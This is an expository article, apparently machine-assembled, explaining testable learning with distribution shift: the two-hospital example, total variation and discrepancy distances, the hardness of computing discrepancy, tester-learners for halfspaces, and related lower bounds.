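# Testable learning with distribution shift: certifying a test set before trusting predictions on it

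## Why can a classifier's error on new, unlabelled data not simply be measured?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a mammogram. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and classical theory assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as those examples. In practice, people also use classifiers in other clinics, in other countries and in later years. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced a learning-theory framework for such changes of source. Its algorithms take labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled inputs from the new one, then either return a classifier with a proven limit on its error at the new source or return none.

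In *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos gives an example with two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records and treatment outcomes, but Hospital B has only patient records. B wants to choose treatments using a model that A trained, so it needs to know how often the model will be wrong about B's patients.

At A, the error is easy to measure. A sets aside 1,000 labelled records before training, then counts the model's mistakes on them. Because these held-out records are a random draw from A's patients, the measured error is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 records, the margin is 1.4 points.

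That calculation uses no data from B, so a low error at A is compatible with any error at B. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of A's patients, all of whom have the same rare condition. If B is the referral centre for that condition, the error at B could be 100%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a hostile version, in which a spammer finds one input that the classifier gets wrong and repeats it until it fills the test set.

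B should label a sample of its own patients where it can. But outcomes may take years to arrive, and privacy rules can forbid anyone from looking at the real test cases. The theory is about what B can still do when it cannot get labels.

### Failures on record

Recent medical studies show how large the gap can get. Several report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on images from Duke University. The model's AUC for classifying the edge of a mass was 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the vendor iCAD. The AUC for malignancy fell less, by 0.12 on average across the study's models. The test sets had 78 images from Duke and about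 a hundred from Emory, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers attribute the drops to distribution shift and the small datasets.

A classifier can also keep ranking cases well on new data while its decisions become much worse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest X-ray network detected 42.4% of edema cases in data from the US National Institutes of Health, where its alarm thresholds were tuned. With the same thresholds, it detected only 0.8% on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, although its AUC for edema was still above 0.82. Yet a different network in the study detected a larger share of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) cases on CheXpert than on its original data, 70.0% against 49.5%. So B cannot get a reliably cautious estimate by subtracting ten points from A's figure.

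Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems examined in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Measuring these AUCs required labels from each health system. The paper adds that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally.

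### The vocabulary, in two dimensions

Suppose each patient's record consists of two measurements, both expressed as deviations from an average. Each patient is then a point in the plane, labelled + if the treatment works and - if it does not.

```
       f             g
        \  +  +  +  /
         \  +  +   /
          \  + +  /
           \  +  /
            \   /         ?
             \ /      ?   ?   ?
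              X     ?   ?   ?
             / \      ?   ?
            /   \         ?
           /  -  \
          /  - -  \
         /  -  -   \
        /  -  -  -  \
```

The plus and minus signs are A's patients, and the question marks are B's. A's labelled patients come from the *training distribution*, and B's patients come from the *test distribution*. Each distribution has a *marginal*, which is the distribution of the points without their labels. B's unlabelled records provide information only about B's marginal.

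A *hypothesis* is the classifier that a learning algorithm returns, and its *error* on a distribution is the probability that it mislabels a random patient from there. The *concept class* is the set of labelling rules from which the true rule, or at least the best one, is assumed to come. The class that matters most here is that of *halfspaces*. In the plane a halfspace is a straight line with + on one side and - on the other, and both f and g in the picture are examples. With d measurements per patient the line becomes a hyperplane, and the rule is

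sign(w · x − τ),

where x is the patient, w is a direction of length one and τ is a threshold: the label is + when w · x is at least τ. If τ = 0 the hyperplane passes through the origin and the halfspace is *homogeneous*. A *general* halfspace may have any threshold.

*Covariate shift* means that the marginal changes while the rule that assigns labels stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because no such scans existed then. The scans have changed, but what counts as abnormal need not have. In practice, both often change. In the chest X-ray study, the patients differed and so did the labelling: the home labels came from automated reading of radiology reports, while another of the outside collections used the consensus of radiologists.

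Theorists therefore separate two settings. In the *realizable* setting one rule in the class labels both A's and B's patients without any error. In the *agnostic* setting no such rule need exist, and the *joint error* measures how far the class falls short:

λ = the minimum, over all rules f in the class, of (training error of f + test error of f).

Both terms of λ use the same f. If some halfspace is wrong on 2% of A's patients and 3% of B's, then λ is at most 5%. If one halfspace is perfect at A and a quite different one is perfect at B, λ can still be large. We also can't determine λ from B's unlabelled records. Suppose the class contains only f and g, and f is the true rule at A. Then λ = 0 if f is also the true rule at B, and λ = 1/2 if B's labels are coin flips, but B's unlabelled records look the same in both cases. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning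 with Distribution Shift*, notes that, in general, λ usually cannot be estimated without test labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that in the agnostic setting the guaranteed error must contain a term proportional to λ.

### What ordinary learning promises, and at what cost

When the training and test distributions are the same, the standard guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule from the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis with error at most ε, where δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples. The learner is *efficient* if it runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. In the agnostic version, the hypothesis's error must be within ε of the smallest error that any rule in the class achieves.

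In ordinary supervised learning, one can make the failure probability δ small by running the learner several times and keeping the hypothesis that does best on labelled held-out examples. Without test labels, nobody can tell which run did best on the test distribution, so Klivans and colleagues had to find a separate argument for this basic step.

Whether a guarantee is of any use depends heavily on the form of the running time. Four forms recur in this subject. Here they are for d = 100 measurements and ε = 0.1, on a machine that performs a billion steps per second:

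| Running time | Steps | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| d^(log 1/ε) | about 40,000 | 40 microseconds |
| 2^d | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| d^(1/ε²) | 10²⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁸³ years |

The second row's count of 40,000 steps uses the natural logarithm; base two would give 4.4 million. Published bounds usually leave a constant in the exponent unspecified, and doubling the exponent would raise the count from 40,000 to 1.6 billion. This "quasi-polynomial" growth is still mild compared with that of d^(1/ε²). Tightening ε to 0.01 raises the quasi-polynomial count to about 1.6 billion, while d^(1/ε²) rises to 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

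The bound d^(1/ε²) can be worse than 2^d, even though it is polynomial in d for a fixed ε. At ε = 0.1, 2^d overtakes it only once d is near 1,000. Such a bound is a mathematical achievement, but it does not give a practical algorithm at any accuracy a hospital would accept.

### Two rules that fit equally well

Computing time is not what stops hospital B, though. Look at the picture again and write x₁ for the horizontal measurement and x₂ for the vertical one. The two rules are

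f(x) = sign(x₁ + x₂) and g(x) = sign(x₂ − x₁).

All of A's patients lie in the upper and lower wedges, where |x₂| is larger than |x₁|. Both f and g assign + in the upper wedge and - in the lower one, which fits every training point. All of B's patients lie in the right wedge. For the patient at (3, 0), f gives + and g gives -, as they do at every other question mark.

Suppose a method must always predict, and let h be the hypothesis it returns. The method receives the same labelled records from A and the same unlabelled records from B whether f or g is true, so it cannot adapt h to the true rule. On each of B's patients, h matches exactly one of the two rules. Its error if f is true and its error if g is true therefore add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. No such method can guarantee a lower expected error on B than tossing a coin for each patient.

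The example's assumptions are all favourable: the setting is realizable, λ is zero, the labelling rule stays the same, and the class is very simple. More data would not help. If only a fraction q of B's patients fell in the right-hand wedge, then by the same calculation no method could guarantee an error below q/2.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that if some region has probability zero in training but positive probability at test time, and nothing constrains the labels there, no learner that relies on the training source can guarantee a low test error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists impossibility theorems showing that, even when the distributions are fixed in advance, for every learner and every number of examples, the learner fails on some labelling function.

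The problem remains even when the training distribution covers the whole space, with no empty wedges like those in A's data. Klivans and colleagues consider training inputs from the standard Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that gives every region some probability, and two halfspaces that face in opposite directions, each with threshold √d. For d = 100, the two rules differ on fewer than one training point in 10²¹, so no realistic sample would distinguish them. Yet if the test population lies beyond one of the thresholds, the rules disagree on every test point.

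A smaller concept class would leave fewer rival rules. If B had good medical reasons to rule out g, the problem in the picture would disappear. But removing rules from the class can raise λ and never lower it, since fewer rules remain that might do well at both hospitals, and B has no labels to check how much λ rose.

### Permission to refuse

B can see, without any labels, that its patients lie where f and g conflict. If they had fallen in the upper and lower wedges, the two rules would have agreed about them, and it would not have mattered which was true. An algorithm that may say "no prediction" can act on the conflict. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that some permission to refuse is necessary, because if the training distribution sits on a single point, refusing is the only protection against arbitrary test inputs.

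*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms of refusal. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the algorithm accepts or refuses the test set as a whole. In PQ learning, the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, it may decline single points and predict on the rest. An algorithm that refused everything would never make a wrong prediction but would be useless, so each model limits refusal. A TDS learner must accept when the training and test marginals are equal, and a PQ learner may decline only a small fraction of points from the training distribution.

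Suppose 95 of every 100 patients at B lie in the upper and lower wedges and five lie on the right, and f and g are the only candidates. A PQ learner can decline to label the five and label the other 95 correctly. A TDS learner with ε = 0.1 can accept the whole set, because the five can add at most 5% to the error. With ε = 0.01, it has to reject the whole set.

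## Why not measure the distance between training and test data?

Hospital B could measure how far its patients' records are from A's and refuse to rely on the predictions when the distance is large. *Domain adaptation*, the branch of learning theory that studies training on one distribution and predicting on another, has used such distances since 2006. But it is hard to find a distance that limits how much the error can change and that B can compute from a realistic number of records in a realistic time.

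### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of patients:

TV = the maximum, over all sets S, of |P_train(S) − P_test(S)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a classifier is trained at hospital A and used at hospital B, and the labelling rule is the same at both, the patients it mislabels form one such set, so its error rates at A and B differ by at most the TV. For example, if its error at A is 2% and the TV is 0.03, its error at B is at most 5%.

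*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) raises two objections to this bound. First, the bound is needlessly pessimistic because the maximum runs over every set of patients, including sets on which no classifier in the class could go wrong. Second, nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

For example, suppose each record consists of d yes-or-no answers, and A's records are uniform over all 2^d combinations. Pick half of the combinations at random, and let B's records be uniform over that half. The total variation distance between A and B is 1/2. But until some combination appears twice, B's sample looks just like a sample from A, so no test can tell them apart. As in the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only after about 2^(d/2) records, which for d = 100 is about 10¹⁵ patients. Klivans and colleagues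 point out that even simple cases of distribution testing require exponentially many samples in the dimension.

### Discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, look only at sets on which two rules in the concept class disagree. Their *discrepancy distance* is

disc = the maximum, over all pairs f₁, f₂ in the class, of |P_train[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] − P_test[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)]|.

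For classification, discrepancy is half of what Ben-David's group calls the HΔH-divergence. The 2009 definition also covers regression, where predictions aren't simply right or wrong. Discrepancy is never larger than TV, because it is a maximum over fewer sets. In the two-hospital example, the rules f and g agree on all of A's patients and disagree on all of B's, so the discrepancy is 1.

The bound on the test error has a four-line proof. Let f* be the rule that attains the joint error λ, and let h be any hypothesis in the class.

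```
test error of h
  ≤ test error of f* + P_test[h ≠ f*]
  ≤ test error of f* + P_train[h ≠ f*] + disc
  ≤ test error of f* + training error of f* + training error of h + disc
  = training error of h + λ + disc
```

The first line holds because wherever h is wrong, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. The second applies the definition of discrepancy to h and f*. The third holds because there are only two labels, so wherever h and f* disagree, one of them is wrong. The last line uses the definition of λ.

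The derivation does not assume covariate shift. If the labelling rule differs between the hospitals, the bound accounts for the difference through λ, which B still cannot measure.

In principle, the bound yields a TDS learner. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest training error, estimates the discrepancy, and accepts if the estimate is small. The chosen rule's training error is at most that of f*, which is at most λ, so the test error is at most 2λ + ε if ε covers the discrepancy and the sampling errors. If the two marginals are equal, the discrepancy is zero and the learner accepts. Klivans and colleagues note that this learner needs few samples. Its weakness is the time it takes to compute the discrepancy.

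### Two examples on a line

Suppose each patient has a single measurement between 0 and 1, and each rule labels a patient + if the measurement is at or above its cut-off. Two rules with cut-offs s < t disagree exactly on the interval from s up to t. The discrepancy is therefore the largest difference between the training and test probabilities of any interval.

Let A's measurements be uniform on [0, 1], and let B's be equally likely to fall on each of the 100 points 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995. Those 100 points have total probability 1 at B and 0 at A, so TV = 1 and the total variation bound is useless. But an interval containing k of the points has length between (k − 1)/100 and (k + 1)/100, so the discrepancy is 0.01. If one cut-off rule is correct at both hospitals and h has a training error of 0.1%, its test error is at most 1.1%.

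The example matters in practice because any sample B collects is a finite set of points, and the total variation (TV) distance between a finite set and a continuous distribution is always 1. So B can't estimate TV distance by plugging in its sample, but it can estimate discrepancy that way.

If B's measurements are instead uniform on [0, 0.5], that interval has probability 1 at B and 1/2 at A. No other set's probability differs more between the two, so TV and discrepancy are both 0.5. Here discrepancy gives no tighter a bound than TV, and the bound on the test error is above 50%.

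### Enough records, too little time

The number of records the estimate needs depends on the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the cut-off rules and d + 1 for halfspaces. There are 2^m ways to label m points, but halfspaces produce only about m^d of them when d is fixed, so there are relatively few disagreement sets whose probabilities a sample could get wrong.

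With m unlabelled records from each hospital and VC dimension v, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues adds a margin of

4 √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

to the estimated discrepancy, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For halfspaces with d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin falls to 0.1 at about 5.2 million records per hospital. That is a lot of patients, though the constants in such bounds are generous. The number grows roughly in proportion to d, whereas the number for total variation grows exponentially.

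The discrepancy between the samples is quick to compute when the records lie on a line. An algorithm sorts all the records and goes through them from left to right, tracking the share of A's records passed so far minus the share of B's. The discrepancy is the highest value of this running difference minus the lowest, counting the zero at the start.

In higher dimensions, there is no single order to walk through the points. Mansour and colleagues describe how to generate every labelling that halfspaces can give to m training points and n test points, in time O((m + n)^(2d)). With 1,000 training points, 1,000 test points and d = 2, that is about 1.6 × 10¹³ steps, or four and a half hours at a billion steps per second. With d = 100, it is about 10⁶⁶⁰ steps.

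*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first hardness result for computing discrepancy. The input is two finite sets of points, each with the uniform distribution on it, whose discrepancy for halfspaces is guaranteed to be either at least 1 − ε or at most ε. Deciding which is NP-hard for every fixed ε, however small. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish a nearly maximal discrepancy from a nearly zero one.

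The proof starts from a 2018 theorem of Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket about fitting noisy labels. Given points labelled + and -, it is NP-hard to tell apart two cases:

- some halfspace labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points correctly;
- no quadratic rule, meaning the sign of a polynomial of degree two, labels more than a fraction 1/2 + ε correctly.

Suppose the + points form one set and the - points form the other. The two sets have nearly equal sizes, since otherwise a constant rule would already beat 1/2 + ε. If a halfspace fits almost all the labels, it disagrees with the rule that always outputs - on almost all of the first set and almost none of the second, so the discrepancy is close to 1.

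Conversely, suppose the discrepancy is clearly above zero. Then some pair of halfspaces disagrees noticeably more often on one set than on the other. Whether two halfspaces agree at x depends on the sign of the product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic polynomial. That quadratic rule would predict the labels better than chance, which the second case excludes. The proof needs the 2018 theorem for this step because the older result, that fitting a single halfspace to noisy labels is hard, would not rule out a good quadratic rule.

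The theorem covers worst-case pairs of point sets, so it does not rule out fast algorithms when A's data follow a known distribution such as the Gaussian, or when the algorithm needs less than the full discrepancy.

### A practical substitute

In 2006, long before this result, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used a workaround in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which introduced the first form of the bound. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sources apart and took its failure as a sign that the sources were close. They warn that this gives no valid upper bound on the test error. The classifier may fail because the sources overlap or because the training procedure missed a better hyperplane.

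They tried it on a program that labels words by part of speech. They trained the program on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of turning words into numbers: the original 3 million features, a random projection of these to 200 dimensions, and structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur alongside features common in both kinds of text.

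| Representation | Training loss | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

For the original features, the distance alone exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, yet the program mislabeled only a quarter of the words. For the random projection, the loss and the distance add up to 0.477, which is less than the error of 0.561. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody measured λ, the training loss stands in for the training error, and the theorem covers only two labels, not a full set of word classes. But a hospital that relied on the sum would have been too pessimistic with the original features and too optimistic with the random projection.

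### What no learner can do if it must always predict

The bound has two terms that fitting A's labels more closely cannot reduce: λ and the discrepancy. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner is guaranteed to succeed when only one of them is small, even under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. The picture of the two hospitals shows covariate shift with a small λ, since λ is zero there. The theorems apply to learners that may not refuse to predict, and success means coming within ε of the test error of the best rule in the class.

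Their example for a small discrepancy uses cut-off rules, with A's patients at 100 evenly spaced points on the line and one of B's patients halfway along the gap to the right of each. Every patient at A is - and every patient at B is +. No point occurs at both hospitals, so a single rule that alternates between - and + labels everyone correctly, and covariate shift holds. The numbers of A's and B's patients in any interval differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is 0.01. At each hospital, some cut-off rule makes no mistakes, but a cut-off that suits one hospital fails at the other, so λ is 0.99. If B's patients had all been - instead, the learner would have received the same data, so it cannot do well in both cases.

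Letting the learner refuse to predict helps when the discrepancy is large, as it is in the picture. With the interleaved points, a discrepancy test would accept the test set, but its guarantee would be worthless because it includes λ.

The example also shows that covariate shift is a weak assumption. When there are far more possible inputs than records, the same input rarely appears in both the training and test samples, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with an unchanged labeling rule.

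A popular response is to reweight A's records so that they resemble B's. Mansour and colleagues propose choosing the weights that minimize the discrepancy. When B's measurements are uniform on [0, 0.5], this means ignoring A's patients above 0.5, and the discrepancy drops from 0.5 to nearly zero. Reweighting cannot help in the right-hand wedge of the picture, where A has no patients. Ben-David and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly harms it in the other.

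In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the class fits the test data perfectly and make very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Even then, the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They do find some settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually much easier to get than labelled ones.

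### Loose bounds for a good classifier

A classifier can do well on the test data even when the discrepancy is large. In the earlier example, A's measurements are uniform on [0, 1] and B's on [0, 0.5]. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off and h has a training error of 0.1%. Then h and the true rule disagree on an interval of length 0.001, which has probability at most 0.002 under B's distribution. The test error is therefore at most 0.2%, but the discrepancy bound gives 50.1%. The discrepancy is so large because of the rules with cut-offs 0 and 0.5. These disagree on half of A's patients, so A's labels have already ruled out at least one of them.

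The bound can be loose even when there is no shift. Suppose the two distributions are identical and the best halfspace is wrong on 10% of patients. If the learner finds that halfspace, its training and test errors are both 10%, but λ is 20%, so the bound is 30%. Mansour and colleagues prove an alternative bound that gives the correct 10% here. Neither bound is always better, and theirs also contains terms that B cannot measure without labels, such as the test error of the best rule for B.

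A natural fix is to drop the pairs of rules unrelated to h. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) considers local versions of discrepancy but argues that they cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation. A year later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues defined a localized discrepancy that compares the learned classifier, which B has, only with rules near it, and they found efficient ways to test it for several concept classes.

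## How can a learner check the assumptions it relies on?

Most fast algorithms for learning halfspaces from noisy labels need the inputs to follow a Gaussian or a similarly regular distribution. If the inputs do not, the proof of correctness no longer applies, and the user gets no warning. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced *testable learning*, a model in which the learner has to check such assumptions itself. TDS learning later extended this model. Testable learning has a single source of data, so only hospital A matters for now.

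Learners make these assumptions because known algorithms are much slower without them. With Gaussian inputs and arbitrary label noise, an algorithm from 2008 comes within ε of the best halfspace's error in time d^(Õ(1/ε²)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For arbitrary inputs, every algorithm Rubinfeld and Vasilyan knew of takes time exponential in d, despite decades of research.

### Accept with a guarantee, or reject

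Let opt be the smallest error that any rule in the concept class achieves on A's patients. A *tester-learner* receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution, then either rejects them or accepts and returns a hypothesis h. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the error of h is at most opt + ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs follow a chosen target distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, it accepts.

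Soundness must hold for every distribution, but completeness applies only to the target distribution. The tester-learner may accept non-Gaussian data, as long as h is still nearly optimal on it. In the original definition, completeness places no condition on the labels, so the tester-learner must accept Gaussian inputs even if their labels are assigned at random.

Without label noise, A needs none of this, because it can simply measure the error of h on held-out records. Some rule in the class is then perfect, so opt = 0, and A can accept whenever the measured error is below ε. On Gaussian inputs the learner succeeds, so the check passes.

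When labels are noisy, the learner does not know opt, the lowest error any halfspace can achieve. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner run with ε = 0.01 whose hypothesis is wrong on about 25% of fresh examples. If some halfspace is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs were not Gaussian, the tester-learner must reject. If the inputs are Gaussian and every halfspace is wrong on at least 24% of examples, it must accept. The measured error is the same in both cases, so the tester-learner cannot use it alone to decide whether to accept.

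### Gaussian enough for halfspaces

No finite sample is enough to test whether the inputs are exactly Gaussian or far from Gaussian in total variation distance. The birthday argument from the previous section applies. The uniform distribution over a very large, fixed set of Gaussian draws is at distance 1 from the Gaussian, but its samples look Gaussian until some point repeats.

A halfspace learner does not need to detect this forgery. If the forged distribution has enough points, every halfspace has nearly the same probability under it as under the Gaussian, and the learner works equally well on both. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only the two properties that the learner's proof uses, which are that in every direction the inputs have light tails and do not bunch up in a narrow strip. They show that both properties hold when the averages of low-degree products of coordinates are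 close to their Gaussian values.

The paper's tester-learner for halfspaces takes time d^(Õ(1/ε⁴)). This is a theoretical result, not a practical algorithm. At ε = 0.1, the paper's formula requires products of degree up to about 281,000, which means computing roughly 10³⁸⁷ averages when d = 100.

### Sandwiching polynomials

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) reduced the running time to d^(Õ(1/ε²)), which matches the ordinary learner's. It also gave a general condition under which checking averages is enough.

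Ordinary agnostic learning by polynomial regression works if, for every rule f in the class, some low-degree polynomial p is close to f on average, meaning that the average of |p − f| under the target distribution is at most ε. The condition for testable learning is stronger. For every f there must be two low-degree polynomials, called *sandwiching polynomials*, with

p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

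and the averages of f − p_low and p_up − f must both be at most ε under the target distribution. This is also called L1 sandwiching. If the polynomials have degree k and their coefficients are not too large, the class is testably learnable in time d^(O(k)) for fixed ε.

The second polynomial is needed because the real data may not follow the target distribution. Since |p − f| is not a polynomial, matching the averages of low-degree products does not bound its average on A's data. But p_up − p_low is a polynomial, so its average on A's data must be close to its average under the target. Since f lies between p_low and p_up, both remain good approximations to f on A's data, and regression works there too.

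Gollakota and colleagues also prove that, conversely, sandwiching polynomials must exist if every distribution that nearly matches the target's low-degree averages also gives every rule in the class nearly the same average as the target does. This condition holds for any function of a fixed number of halfspaces when the target is Gaussian or belongs to a broad family of similar distributions. However, the tester must know the target's low-degree averages in advance.

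### When checking costs more than learning

For some classes, the check takes far more data than the learning. Suppose each patient's record has 100 yes-or-no answers and the target distribution is uniform over all combinations. A rule is *monotone* if changing an answer from no to yes never changes the label from + to -. This restricts the labels of two patients only when one has a yes everywhere the other does. The probability that two random patients form such a pair is 2 × (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10 trillion. Among 100,000 random patients, there is a 99.7% chance that no such pair exists, in which case every labelling of them fits some monotone rule.

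Suppose those 100,000 patients are labeled by coin flips and A's distribution is uniform over them. Some monotone rule labels every patient correctly, so opt = 0. A tester-learner that sees 30 records will almost certainly see no repeats, so the inputs look uniform over all combinations and it has to accept. But the 30 records give no information about the other 99,970 labels, so the tester-learner's error will be close to 1/2.

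The size of such a set can grow exponentially with d. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every tester-learner for monotone rules needs 2^(Ω(d)) examples, although ordinary agnostic learning under the uniform distribution needs only 2^(Õ(√d)) for fixed ε. They prove the same lower bound for convex sets under the Gaussian distribution. So no general method can add a test to every existing learner without sometimes requiring many more examples.

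Gollakota and colleagues traced these failures to *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Take m random inputs from the target distribution, label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and find the rule whose correlation with the labels is largest in absolute value. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the average of that largest value, and it equals 1 if the class can fit every labelling. They prove that

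- if R_m ≤ ε/5, then m + O(1/ε²) examples are enough for testable learning;
- if R_M ≥ 5ε for some M of at least order 1/ε², then testable learning needs at least on the order of √M examples.

The tester behind the upper bound computes how well the class could fit random labels on A's inputs, without comparing those inputs with the target. It rejects if the result is above ε/4. If it accepts, the learner returns the rule with the lowest training error. This settles how many examples are needed, up to a square, but the computation may be very slow.

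The lower bound also implies that sandwiching polynomials for monotone rules must have degree at least of order d/log d, even for a constant error, unless their coefficients are enormous. Ordinary approximating polynomials need a degree of only about √d.

### Polynomial time for halfspaces

Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds, which cover every algorithm that uses data only through approximate averages, show that even ordinary learners need the exponent 1/ε² to reach opt + ε under arbitrary noise. In March 2023, *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) independently showed that accepting a weaker guarantee allows faster algorithms. Their tester-learners for homogeneous halfspaces with Gaussian inputs run in time polynomial in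 d and 1/ε and certify an error of O(opt) + ε. Unlike the earlier tests, theirs use the labels, because they check the data around a candidate halfspace that the learner has already found.

The O in this bound stands for an unspecified constant factor. If the constant were 5, an optimum of 2% would give a useful limit of 10% + ε, but an optimum of 10% would give a limit of 50% + ε, which is no better than tossing a coin.

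The first group also reached opt + ε in polynomial time under *Massart noise*. In this model, a halfspace generates the labels, and each label is then flipped with a probability that can vary from patient to patient but never exceeds some η below 1/2. Their guarantee relies on the noise having this form, so it replaces one unchecked assumption with another.

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) removed that gap. Its tester-learner must accept when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart, but whenever it accepts, its opt + ε guarantee holds for any labels. It runs in polynomial time if the noise bound η is a constant below 1/2. When η is exactly 1/2, the labels can be coin flips. Every classifier then has error 1/2, so learning is trivial, but certifying that no halfspace does better takes time d^(Ω(1/ε²)) in the SQ model. This is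 because the hard cases for agnostic learning are labels with a hidden pattern that no fast SQ algorithm can distinguish from coin flips.

General halfspaces, which may have any threshold, are harder because one label can be very rare. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gave the first tester-learner for them under this noise, with running time d^(polylog(1/ε)) for fixed η. An SQ lower bound indicates that even ordinary learners need quasi-polynomial time here. The paper also finds that testing, unlike ordinary learning, requires the exponent to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 100 when η = 0.45.

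The table compares running times with and without the check. Inputs are Gaussian except in the last row, where they are uniform yes-or-no answers and ε is fixed.

| Class and noise | Error | Ordinary learner | Tester-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces, any noise | opt + ε | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) |
| Homogeneous halfspaces, any noise | O(opt) + ε | polynomial | polynomial |
| Homogeneous halfspaces, Massart, fixed η < 1/2 | opt + ε | polynomial | polynomial |
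| General halfspaces, Massart, fixed η < 1/2 | opt + ε | d^(O(log 1/ε)) | d^(polylog(1/ε)) |
| Monotone rules, any noise | opt + ε | 2^(Õ(√d)) | at least 2^(Ω(d)) |

### Choosing which patients to label

A learner might do better if it could request the label of any input, including inputs that no patient has. These requests, called *membership queries*, greatly speed up some ordinary learners. For rules that depend on only k of d yes-or-no answers, queries reduce the running time to 2^(O(k)) times a polynomial in d, whereas SQ algorithms need d^(Ω(k)).

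Membership queries lose most of their advantage in testable learning. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that if a tester-learner with queries runs in time t, then an ordinary agnostic learner can succeed without queries in time polynomial in t. The proof uses the tester-learner to decide whether a set of labels is pure noise or follows some rule in the class. In the simplest case, one picks a random function r, answers every query according to r, and keeps only the examples whose labels agree with r.

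If the labels are noise, the remaining inputs still follow the target distribution, so the tester-learner must accept, and its error will be near 1/2. If the labels follow a rule in the class, that rule agrees with r on every remaining example, so the tester-learner must either reject or return an accurate hypothesis. Whether it accepts, and with what error, therefore shows which case holds, even though the answers to its queries were random bits. An earlier theorem turns any method for telling the two cases apart into an agnostic learner.

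Queries might still make testable learning itself faster. For monotone rules, for instance, the theorem leaves open the whole range between 2^(Õ(√d)) and 2^(Ω(d)). Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries give at most a polynomial speed-up there too.

### From learners back to distances

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, show that a tester-learner can also be used to compare distributions. They measure the distance between an unknown distribution and a known one by the largest difference in probability that any rule in a class can detect. To test it, they label samples from the unknown distribution 1 and samples from the known one 0, then run a tester-learner on the mixture. The best rule's error is

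opt = 1/2 − distance/2,

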